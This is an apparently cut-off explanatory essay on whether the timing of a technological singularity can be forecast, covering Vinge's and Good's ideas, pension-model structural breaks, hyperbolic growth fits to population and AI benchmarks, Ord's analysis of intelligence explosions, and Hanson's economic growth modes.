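# Can the point at which current models fail be located in advance, and how can anyone plan if it cannot?

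## What does it mean for current models to have to be discarded?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive technological progress and existing models of human affairs stop working. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in *Technological Singularity* (1993), and writers on artificial intelligence, economics and the long-term future have argued about it since. Much of the argument does not distinguish date forecasts, which predict when the change will come, from content forecasts, which predict what the world will be like after it. Either kind of forecast is possible without the other. We can know the date of an election without knowing who will win, and a seismologist can describe what a large earthquake would do to a city without being able to predict the year.

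Vinge's claim that people would have to discard their models is relevant to both sorts of forecast. Its meaning depends on what a model is and how it can go wrong.

### Wrong inputs and structural breaks

A model is a set of stated relations between quantities that turns assumed numbers (the inputs) into a prediction. Pension projections are a convenient example because governments publish both the relations and the inputs, and because the projections run for most of a century. Social Security, the American public pension, gets most of its money from a payroll tax. Employees and employers each pay 6.2 percent on earnings up to $184,500 in 2026, according to the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare's *Highlights of the 2026 Report* (2026). Social Security's trustees project its finances 75 years ahead, to 2100.

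Their main relations appear in the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) (the initials stand for Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance). Output is the product of output per hour worked, the number of people employed and the hours that each of them works. Pay then follows output, because the trustees assume that in the long run workers as a group will receive a roughly constant share of it. Leaving out fringe benefits and earnings above the ceiling:

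taxable pay = labour's share of output × output per hour × workers × hours per worker

Suppose the trustees expect output to grow by 3 percent a year and it grows by 2 percent. After thirty years, output and tax revenue are both about a quarter smaller than they expected. That is a serious error, but replacing 3 with 2 in the same equation gives the right answer. Errors of this kind are routine. The architects of the 1983 Social Security reform assumed that wages would grow by 1.5 percent a year after inflation, but the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) puts the average for the past 20 years at about 0.9 percent. Over 20 years, that difference leaves wages about 11 percent below the assumed path.

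The trustees allow for wrong inputs by running the model three times. They assume that output per hour grows by 1.93 percent a year in the favourable run, 1.63 in the middle one and 1.33 in the unfavourable one, and they vary the other economic and demographic assumptions too. The combined trust fund runs out in 2048, 2034 and 2032 respectively. The Social Security Administration considers it unlikely that costs, as a share of taxable pay, will fall outside the range of these runs.

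A structural break is a change in the relations between a model's variables. Suppose machines come to do nearly all the work, so that output no longer depends on human labour. If output doubles while labour's share of it falls from 0.6 to 0.15, taxable pay halves. In the trustees' model, faster growth goes with healthier pension finances, but here revenue collapses as output grows. A forecaster who correctly predicted the doubling and entered it as higher productivity would therefore forecast pension finances less accurately than one who missed it.

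The three runs do not cover this case. Labour's share in 2035 is 0.620 in the favourable run and 0.605 in the unfavourable one, and it stays roughly constant afterwards. The estimate for 2025, 0.580, is already below both, so the trustees are counting on a return towards the historical average. They treat artificial intelligence (AI) only as an influence on productivity. In *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026), the Social Security Administration's actuaries suggest that AI may help lift productivity growth from its recent slow pace to the long-run average the trustees already assume. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) likewise expects productivity to grow faster as generative AI spreads. This approach is sensible for a technology that makes each worker more productive, but it would miss the main effect of one that replaced workers.

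The line between the two kinds of error is less sharp than the example makes it look. Labour's share is also a number, and somebody could set it to 0.15 and run the model again. A change that breaks a narrow model can be an input in a wider one. But they would also have to change much else in the projection that assumes most adults live by working, including an unemployment rate that settles at 4.5 percent and a benefit formula that follows the national average wage.

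Structural breaks are fairly common, and modellers often repair their models afterwards. The Social Security Administration's actuaries believe that the relation between unemployment and labour force participation has shifted. For the 2021 report, they brought their model closer to the new relation, using data that ran to the end of the last full economic cycle. They had time to observe the change in the data and re-estimate the relation. For people to have to discard their models in Vinge's sense, a break has to affect most of a model's relations at once, and either happen too fast or leave conditions too strange for anyone to re-estimate them.

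### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered this subject through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the accelerating progress of technology. He wrote that it appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam gives the conversation one sentence and does not make clear which of them used the phrase, though later writers credit von Neumann. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so that it has no limit there. It is unclear whether either man meant the word so strictly.

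Ulam's sentence describes a trend but offers no mechanism. The British statistician I. J. Good (1966) provided one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a passage that Vinge later quoted, Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design more capable AI systems over repeated rounds. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep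 it under control.

Vinge took the mechanism from Good and the word "singularity" from von Neumann, but changed what the word meant. He thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, in his view, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Vinge was also a novelist, and he reported that more and more writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". The wall had once seemed millions of years away, and now it seemed close.

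### Vinge's argument

The argument starts from the premise that technology will soon produce entities more intelligent than humans. Vinge lists several ways this could happen. Engineers might build superhumanly intelligent computers, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. The link between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human intellect directly. All but the biological route depend on computer hardware, which was improving steadily enough that Vinge felt confident giving a range of dates for the arrival of such entities, 2005 to 2030.

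Once greater intelligence drives progress, progress becomes much faster. This includes progress in creating still more intelligent entities, so each round takes less time than the one before. People then no longer set the pace of change or do the inventing, and human precedent is no longer a guide to what happens next.

Vinge supports this last step with an analogy. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variant in the real world. Humans can simulate this test in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Entities that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would create a regime as different from the human past as the human past is from the lives of other animals. The analogy is a good reason to expect a very large difference, but a weaker reason to think that the difference must take people by surprise, because people,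 unlike animals, have models of the future to discard.

A plainer consideration about evidence seems to me to carry more of the weight than the analogy does.

Every model of human affairs is based on records from a period when humans were the most intelligent agents on Earth. The pension actuaries use at most 65 years of productivity data, because older figures are less reliable. Even a thousand years of perfect figures would include none from an economy in which something other than humans did the inventing.

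How much of a model survives also depends on the kind of superhuman intelligence. Vinge separates "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in quality as well as speed. He asks whether a dog's mind, run for a thousand years, would ever produce a human insight. A world of fast but humanlike minds might resemble the present one at a higher speed, in which case the problem with current models would be closer to a wrong input than to a structural break. Vinge thought the best guesses about the aftermath would come from considering strong superhumanity, and his case for discarding old models is much more persuasive there.

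The name "singularity" has misled many readers into thinking that some quantity must become infinite. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited comments on the idea, and Vinge replied to them. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that adding a simple resistive term, meaning some friction that holds growth back, removes the singularity from any equation, and that such friction always exists. Vinge agreed that nothing need become infinite. He had meant a point where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description.

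The function y = |x| has a singularity of this mild kind, a corner at zero. The line y = −x fits every point to the left of zero but none to the right, where its error grows with distance from zero. The function never becomes infinite, and the points on the left don't show where the corner is.

If people need a more complicated description, then presumably one exists, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody could know what comes next. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, said only that what lies beyond the point is "less knowable/predictable than before". Whether it is unknowable in principle is a separate dispute.

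### Sorting out the claims

Several people in Hanson's discussion complained that the word "singularity" covered too much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims: verticality, that technological development will at some point become extremely fast; superintelligence, that an intelligence far above the human level will come into existence; and unpredictability, that people cannot know what lies beyond. Vinge seemed to Bostrom to believe all three, but it was unclear which belonged to the definition. If the first two claims came true but the results were foreseeable, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom regarded this as a question about words. He had a more substantial objection to unpredictability, which holds that people cannot know anything about the aftermath. That is a far stronger claim than that they know little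 about it now, and anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to steer the outcome.

In the same discussion the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported a different division, by the futurist Anders Sandberg:

- The Transcension, in which people become something more than human and beyond present understanding.
- The Inflexion Point, where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow, as on an S-shaped curve.
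- The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what goes on.

These are different kinds of thing, and locating them would take different kinds of evidence. An inflexion point is a feature of a curve, and a model of the curve can include it without failing. A wall depends on what the forecaster knows as well as on the world, so two people could put it at different dates without either being mistaken, and it would recede as they learned more. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of the three ideas because so many discussions of it end with the claim that nobody can predict anything, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God.

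The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the arguments, rather than the definitions, into three schools of thought, each with a moderate core claim and a strong claim built on it.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI among them, with fair precision |
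| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will improve on human intelligence and make a future different in kind from the past | Predicting a smarter mind requires being at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges until it meets physical limits |

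If each improvement leads on average to *k* others of similar size, a single improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in all. If *k* is 0.9, the total is ten and the process dies out. The strong claim about an explosion is that *k* exceeds 1, in which case the sum has no limit and only physical constraints end the growth. Good showed that the loop exists, but not that *k* is above 1.

The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky points out, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend the historical trend in computer hardware to predict the technology of 2099, after smarter-than-human AI has arrived. On the strong event horizon thesis, this is hopeless because the forecaster would have to outguess minds better than their own. On the strong explosion thesis, the predicted curve is too slow because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors rather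 than human brains. The two theses also conflict with each other, because predicting that intelligence will climb rapidly to its physical limits is itself a bold forecast of what the future will contain.

One school predicts when current models will fail, and another holds that we can know nothing about what follows. These views conflict only when someone extends the trend past that point. Vinge could consistently use the hardware trend to date the arrival of superhuman intelligence while professing ignorance of what came after. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument about machines that design machines does not depend on it.

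A pension trustee who took Vinge seriously would therefore want answers to several separate questions. When will the change come, and can anyone predict the date from a growth curve, economic history or a panel of forecasters? Will there be any warning, or will people learn of the change only after their projections have failed? What will the world be like afterwards, and will any present knowledge still apply? And what should the trustee do meanwhile, when tax rates and pension ages must be set now for people who will retire in 2070?

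## Can a growth curve give the date?

The most direct way to date a singularity in Vinge's sense is to find a quantity whose growth keeps speeding up, fit an equation to its past values, and calculate when the equation reaches infinity. An equation that reaches infinity in a finite time has a finite-time singularity, and the date when this happens is its blow-up date, written t*. The method is appealing because it relies on measurements, while other forecasters rely on judgement. It has also been tested in public for a long time, and the most famous date it has produced is 13 November 2026.

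### How growth reaches infinity

A quantity that grows by 3 percent a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, doubles about every 23 years however large it gets. It eventually passes every finite level but never becomes infinite. To reach infinity on a definite date, it has to grow at a rate that itself rises with its size. Modellers usually write this as

dx/dt = k × x^r

Here x is the quantity, dx/dt is the amount it gains per year, k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly the yearly gain depends on x. Dividing the yearly gain by x gives the growth rate, g = k × x^(r−1). When r is 1, g is constant and growth is exponential. As x increases, g falls if r is below 1 and rises if r is above 1.

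If r is 2, each doubling of x also doubles the growth rate, which halves the time until the next doubling. Starting from 3 percent, the first doubling takes about 17 years, the second about 8 and the third about 4. Infinitely many doublings fit into 33 years, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1.

For other exponents, the calculation adds up small steps. To climb a small step dx, the quantity needs a time of dx/(k × x^r). Adding these times for every step from today's level, x₀, up to infinity gives a finite total whenever r exceeds 1:

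t* = 1 / (k × (r − 1) × x₀^(r−1)) = 1 / (g × (r − 1))

The result is in years from now, and g is today's growth rate. With g at 3 percent:

| Exponent r | Length of the first doubling | Each later doubling is shorter by | Years until t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 19.5 years | 29% | 67 |
| 1.2 | 21.6 years | 13% | 167 |
| 1.05 | 22.7 years | 3% | 667 |
| 1 | 23.1 years | 0% | never |

The quantity reaches infinity in the 27th century if r is 1.05, but never does if r is 1. Its first doubling takes 22.7 years in the first case and 23.1 years in the second. Few economic or demographic records are good enough to reveal that five-month difference, even if they cover the whole doubling.

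Small errors in r therefore move the date by decades or centuries. If the estimate of r is 1.2, give or take 0.05, the blow-up date is between 133 and 222 years away. If the estimate is 1.05, with the same margin of error, the range runs from 333 years to never. Errors in g matter less. If growth is 2 percent instead of 3, every date in the table is 50 percent further away.

### The population curve of 1960

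In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) applied this kind of equation to world population. Population models of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. People can form coalitions against the hazards of nature, and a larger population may form more effective ones. The equation therefore let the growth rate rise with population.

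To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

population = 179 billion / (years left until 2026.87)^0.990

In the growth equation above, r is about 2.01. The engineers put the error at ±5.5 years for the date and ±0.009 for the exponent, 0.990. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

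The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, but an error of five and a half years is too large to pick out a day. The choice of the 13th was a joke, since it was the lead author's birthday and a Friday in 2026. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that he did not really believe the population would become infinite. The paper was a warning about what would happen if nothing changed, and recommended roughly halving the birth rate.

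The real population figures in this table are rounded.

| Year | Fitted curve (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

The curve forecast the total population well for more than thirty years. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose essay in *Science* is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), found that it beat the projections of professional demographers, who kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Accounts differ slightly on when the population fell behind the curve. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts it around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday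 November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

The growth rate departed from the curve much sooner than the total did. On the fitted curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have risen from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3 percent in 1994 and 14 percent in 2020. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), the actual rate peaked in 1963 at about 2.3 percent. It has since fallen to around 1 percent. In the early 1960s the population was growing faster than the curve, which is why it got ahead. But the equation's central assumption, that more people means faster growth, stopped holding within about three years of publication, and this did not show in the total for another thirty. This was a structural break in the sense used in the previous section. A forecaster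 who put the 1963 growth rate into the formula for t* would have brought the blow-up date forward to 2006, just as growth was about to slow.

Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that the lead author "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The model required ever faster growth, but it failed decades before its date because people had fewer children. The equation had no term for such a change of behaviour. Today's birth rate is slightly less than half that of 1960, close to what the engineers had recommended.

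### What the error bars left out

The error of 5.5 years, small for a date 66 years away, measures only how far noise in the 24 estimates could shift the date if the equation is right. It doesn't cover the possibility that the equation is wrong or about to stop being right.

Von Foerster and colleagues also argued that they were hardly extrapolating at all, since they had two thousand years of data and needed to go only about 4 percent further in time. Over that 4 percent, however, the curve rises from under 3 billion people to infinity. They also playfully ran the curve backwards and found that it put the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. An equation can fit two thousand years of data very well and still give absurd results outside that period.

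Even assuming the equation's general form is right, the date is less certain than the error bars suggest, because a later date with a larger exponent can also fit the data. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, shows that a blow-up date near 2100 fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17 instead of 0.99. In 2001, the physicists Johansen and Sornette fitted data up to 2000 using blow-up dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and obtained exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Yakovenko (2025) reports their results in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* and considers the scatter in the data large enough for all three exponents to be consistent with 1.

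The physicist Yakovenko repeated the 1960 exercise with population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. A simple hyperbola, in which population is proportional to 1 divided by the time remaining until the blow-up date, fits the years from 1700 to 2000 and puts that date at 2030. This is close to the original date, even with 65 more years of data. The hyperbola does not fit the millennia before about 1700, which follow a slower curve with a blow-up date of 3130. Around 1693 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale burning of fossil fuels.

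This undermines the 1960 claim by von Foerster and colleagues that Charlemagne, given their equation and the population evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Elizabeth I to within 110. On Yakovenko's curves, an Elizabethan statistician with perfect records would have been wrong by about 1,100 years. The population figures for those periods are reconstructions, so neither claim is secure. But if Yakovenko is right, the date could be predicted from the data only after the Industrial Revolution had changed the relation that produced it.

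After 2000 the data diverge from the hyperbola, and Yakovenko modifies the formula to fit them. He replaces the time remaining, 2030 − t, with √((2030 − t)² + 32²), which never reaches zero. The blow-up becomes a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations' medium projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's formula is symmetrical about 2030, so it assumes, without support from the data, that the population will shrink after that year exactly as fast as it grew before. Popular Science's figure of about 8.3 billion for the current world population is already above the predicted peak, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank numbers, which are slightly lower than the UN's.

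The 32-year figure matters more here than the peak because a forecaster would want to know in advance when the real population will diverge widely from the hyperbola, and this happens roughly 32 years before t*. Yakovenko could estimate the figure because the slowdown had already started. Johansen and Sornette, whose data stopped in 2000, fitted hyperbolas with no such term.

### Curves fitted to AI

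Population is at best an indirect measure of technological progress. If AI is what ends human control over the pace of change, fitting the curve to AI itself seems more sensible.

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, did this, half in jest, for five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model
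- the gaps between major model releases
- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI

He first looked for the single blow-up date that best fitted all five together. The best fit was always the latest date his search allowed, because straight lines fitted most of the data well and a hyperbola with a very distant blow-up is almost straight over a few years. A program that searches up to 2100 will therefore report 2100, which a less careful analyst might mistake for a real finding.

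Pedersen then checked whether the fit for each measure peaked at a definite date. Only the count of papers did, and its date was in 2034. When he dropped that series, the date went back to the edge of the search range. When he corrected three exam scores after a reader pointed out mistakes, the date did not change, because the exam had never influenced it. He concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them is accelerating.

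The part about excitement is fair, but the part about constant improvement doesn't follow. An exam score cannot rise above 100 percent, so it could never show a blow-up, however fast the models improved. Pedersen fitted the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar, and a straight line on that scale means exponential growth. The Copilot series has only two data points, so a hyperbola of this type can fit it exactly. The exercise is much better evidence about the method than about AI, because with short, noisy series, whether a date appears at all depends on what the analyst chooses to measure and on what scale.

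A dispute in 2025 concerned a more serious measure. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time it takes a skilled person. A contributor to an online forum fitted hyperbolas to METR's figures and reported that they matched much better than an exponential curve. The date at which the hyperbola reached infinity depended on how sharply he let it turn upwards. The simplest version gave November 2025, and the next four gave May 2026, November 2026 and two dates in 2027. The first three dates have passed, and AI systems still fail at many long tasks.

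A critic who reran the code found that the comparison was unfair because the program fitted the two kinds of curve differently. It fitted the hyperbola by minimising errors in the task lengths themselves, and the exponential by minimising errors in their logarithms, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. A curve fitted to the logarithms can miss the longest tasks by many minutes, and the comparison then measured error in minutes. When the critic fitted both curves to the raw lengths, the exponential had about half the total error of the hyperbola he compared it with. The exponential also had the smaller error when he fitted both to the logarithms. The original poster accepted the correction.

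The critic did not claim that exponential growth would continue. Over the same data, an exponential curve, one that accelerates even faster, and an S-shaped curve that levels off looked almost identical by eye, but they imply very different futures.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) raises a further difficulty with task length. He compares it to the average time that a machine runs between failures. That time goes to infinity when the machine stops failing, even if its reliability has only risen from 99.9 percent to 100 percent. An infinite task length would mean that an AI system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. So even an accurate prediction of when task length will become infinite would not give a date for superintelligence.

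### Accelerating growth with no blow-up date

Ord's main subject is recursive self-improvement. Many models of it use the growth equation with which this section began, and they obtain the exponent from the economics of research. The output of a research field depends on the number of researchers, raised to a power λ. This is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. A second number, β, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the field advances. If AI systems do the research, and if the research lets the same computers run more of them, then progress feeds back into the number of researchers. With the amount of computing power held fixed, the exponent works out as

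r = 1 + λ − β

So there is a blow-up date if λ is greater than β. With invented values of λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2. Raising β to 0.65 lowers r to 1.05, and if β is 0.7 there is no date. The forecast depends on a small difference between two quantities that are hard to measure.

Ord points out that the equation itself is also a choice. With a power of x on the right-hand side, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on some date. With other functions it may not. Write A for the capability of AI and f(A) for the speed at which it improves. The time needed for a small gain dA is dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

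t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from today's level to infinity

If this sum is finite, there is a blow-up date, and if it grows without limit there isn't. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

The function f(A) = A × log A does not meet this condition. Capability then grows faster than any exponential, but it stays finite at every date because the sum has no limit. Starting from 10, it reaches about 500 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. Ord suggests that such a function might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. If the logarithm is squared, capability again becomes infinite at a finite date.

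Accelerating growth is therefore not enough to infer a date. Ord's example is a measure of AI that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability never becomes infinite, though someone who knew only the power-law equation would conclude that a blow-up was coming. The blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity, and any record covers a limited range. Ord concludes that without a strong assumption about the form of f, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm a blow-up nor rule it out.

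Ord's second argument makes these functions between exponential growth and a blow-up much more important than their very narrow range might suggest. The equations so far assume that each improvement contributes to the next one instantly. In reality, a person or an AI system has to design, train and test a new model before that model can do any research. The time this takes is called the generation time.

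If every round takes at least a month, at most 120 rounds fit into the next ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability after ten years is finite, however large the gains per round. Capability can reach infinity by a definite date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, so the rounds must shrink towards zero length, and fast enough that their total length is finite. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on add up to an unlimited time, whereas rounds of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to one year. If the rounds shrink fast enough, capability reaches infinity even if each round adds only the same fixed amount.

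The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple case in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them do the research that produces the doublings. After the first doubling, the AI systems also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, with speed becoming infinite after four years.

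If each doubling takes at least three months, perhaps because factories need that long to change over, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years, but every later one takes three months. At year four, the supposed blow-up date, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. By year ten they have doubled 29 times and are about 500 million times as fast. Growth on this scale would overturn most models of the economy, but the curve gives no date for the change, because after 3.75 years it is an ordinary, though very steep, exponential.

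Ord considers a minimum of this kind very likely. Some rounds of improvement can take seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software around it. But such changes affect a small part of what makes a system capable, and their benefits soon run out if the rest stays the same. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. On this account, growth normally accelerates without a blow-up. Ord expects it to speed up while AI takes over the research, settle into a faster exponential when rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally level off.

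The argument against reaching infinity is convincing, but a hyperbola could still describe AI progress well over a huge range of capability before the minimum generation time begins to matter, as Ord accepts. It could not describe the last stretch before t*, and the date is calculated from that stretch.

Demographers made a related objection to the 1960 paper, that a human population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes (The Week, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). They were right, but doublings on the fitted curve do not become that short until the middle of 2025. A much more realistic limit would have been more useful. A forecaster in 1960 who assumed that humanity could never double in less than 20 years would have concluded that the curve must fail by 1987.

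### A latest date for the model, not a date for the event

t* gives the latest date by which the model must fail, though it is not the date on which anything happens. A population, an economy or a stock of computers cannot be infinite, so an equation in which one of them reaches infinity in 2030 must be wrong by 2030 at the latest. Physicists often treat infinities in their equations this way. Ord suggests doing the same for models of AI and concluding that something the model leaves out has to take over at some point before t*.

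This reasoning has worked in physics. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi proposed a theory of the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. The theory agreed well with experiments at low energies. But the probability it gives for two particles to interact keeps rising with the energy of their collision, and would exceed 100 percent at several hundred gigaelectronvolts (GeV, a unit of energy). Physicists therefore knew that something new had to appear below that energy. In 1983 an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, detected the W boson, a particle that carries the weak force, with a mass equivalent to about 80 GeV, far below that limit.

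The physicists had two advantages that a growth forecaster lacks. Their bound stayed fixed because the strength of the weak force does not change from one decade to the next, whereas the constants in the population equation did change. On Yakovenko's figures, theblow-up date in 1690 was the year 3130, but within a few decades it had moved to 2030. The old curve failed more than 1,400 years before its blow-up date because growth sped up, and the new curve failed because growth slowed down. A forecaster also cannot tell from a blow-up date whether growth will turn out faster or slower than the model predicts.

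The physicists could also be confident that the failure of Fermi's theory meant there was new physics to discover. A probability above 100 percent is impossible, and the particles would still collide at high energies, so some other law had to govern them. A growth curve, however, may fail only because growth has slowed, as it did for population. The fall in birth rates was one of the largest social changes of the twentieth century, but demographers revised their projections, and people did not have to discard their models of human affairs.

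Anyone who plans with an accelerating curve can still use t* as a limit on how far ahead to project. If a curve fitted to AI progress has a blow-up date in 2034, nobody should use it to project the state of AI in 2040, or trust it much for the years just before 2034. Knowing a minimum generation time makes the limit earlier. The blow-up date does not imply that superintelligence will arrive by 2034, because the curve may fail by flattening out.

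A model can also fail without having a blow-up date. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would make a decade of progress every year. That would be enough for Vinge's argument. The pension trustees' projections assume steady growth in output per hour, which is the case where r equals 1. Their equation never reaches infinity in finite time, but it would still fail if machines replaced most workers.

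## Do past transitions in economic history show when the next is due?

No one can tell from a single growth curve when the relations behind it will change. But the world economy has gone through such changes before, when people took up farming and again when they industrialised. If those transitions follow a pattern, it might show roughly when to expect another.

### Growth in steps

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a series of growth modes to 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million years ago. Within each mode, output doubles at a steady pace until a much faster mode takes over. His preferred version had three modes and an average error of 1.7 percent. The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004.

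| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Growth in output during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | at least 590-fold by 2000 |

Hanson's equation lets neighbouring modes overlap, and farming and industry overlap for so long that industry dominates only from 2020. When he wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and the doubling time should have fallen towards 6.3 years as industry came to dominate. Instead, the doubling that began in 2000 took 19 years.

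To predict the next mode, Hanson assumes it will resemble an earlier one in how much it speeds up growth and how much output grows before it arrives. He measures the wait in output rather than years because a new way of growing may need an economy of a certain size, or may be easier to discover in a larger one.

Growth was about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 145 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson also counts the evolution of larger animal brains as an earlier mode, and growth under hunting was about 150 times as fast as in that mode. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

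The dates depend on which version of the model he uses and on what he assumes will repeat.

| Version of the model | What repeats | Dates for the next mode | Date if it repeats brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four exponentials added together | Growth in world output | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| Three overlapping modes | Growth in world output | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| Three overlapping modes | Growth in the mode's own contribution | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

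These dates span two centuries, even though they all come from the same data, and three of them had passed before Hanson finished the paper. More careful modelling would not help much with so few cases. If the length of every mode is a random draw from one fixed distribution, the fourth has a one-in-four chance of being the shortest and a one-in-four chance of being the longest, so half the time it falls outside the range of the first three.

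Hanson tested the method using only data up to 1900. The three-mode model then put industry's takeover at about 2060 instead of 2020, and predicted 22-fold growth in the twentieth century, when output actually grew 37-fold. The four-exponential version predicted 35-fold growth. The estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years, and Hanson concluded that the method is less reliable about timing than about growth rates. This test was easier than forecasting the next transition today, because by 1900 industry was already growing fast enough to show in the data, whereas the next mode may not have left any trace yet.

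His estimate of the speed also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an early announcement of the work, Hanson (1998) gave a doubling time between one month and four years. In the final version, from December 2000, he wrote that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days. He opened his 2008 essay on an economy run by machine minds, "Economics of the Singularity", by saying that he expects a break more dramatic than the farming and industrial revolutions. On his blog, he called this a bit too bold, since his own draft had said only that such a break may come.

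### Growth that speeds up continuously

Growth may instead have accelerated all along, with the revolutions as deviations from a smooth trend. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) offered a reason to expect this. In his model, a larger population has more ideas, so its technology improves faster. Better technology produces more food, and the population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. The larger population then improves technology faster still.

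If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, the growth rate of population is too. This is the hyperbolic equation from the previous section with r equal to 2. Kremer fitted the model to population figures going back a million years. Two of his estimates of r are 2.03 and 2.22, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020).

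Roodman, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, replaced population with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He also added chance:

growth rate = s × output^B + δ + a random shock

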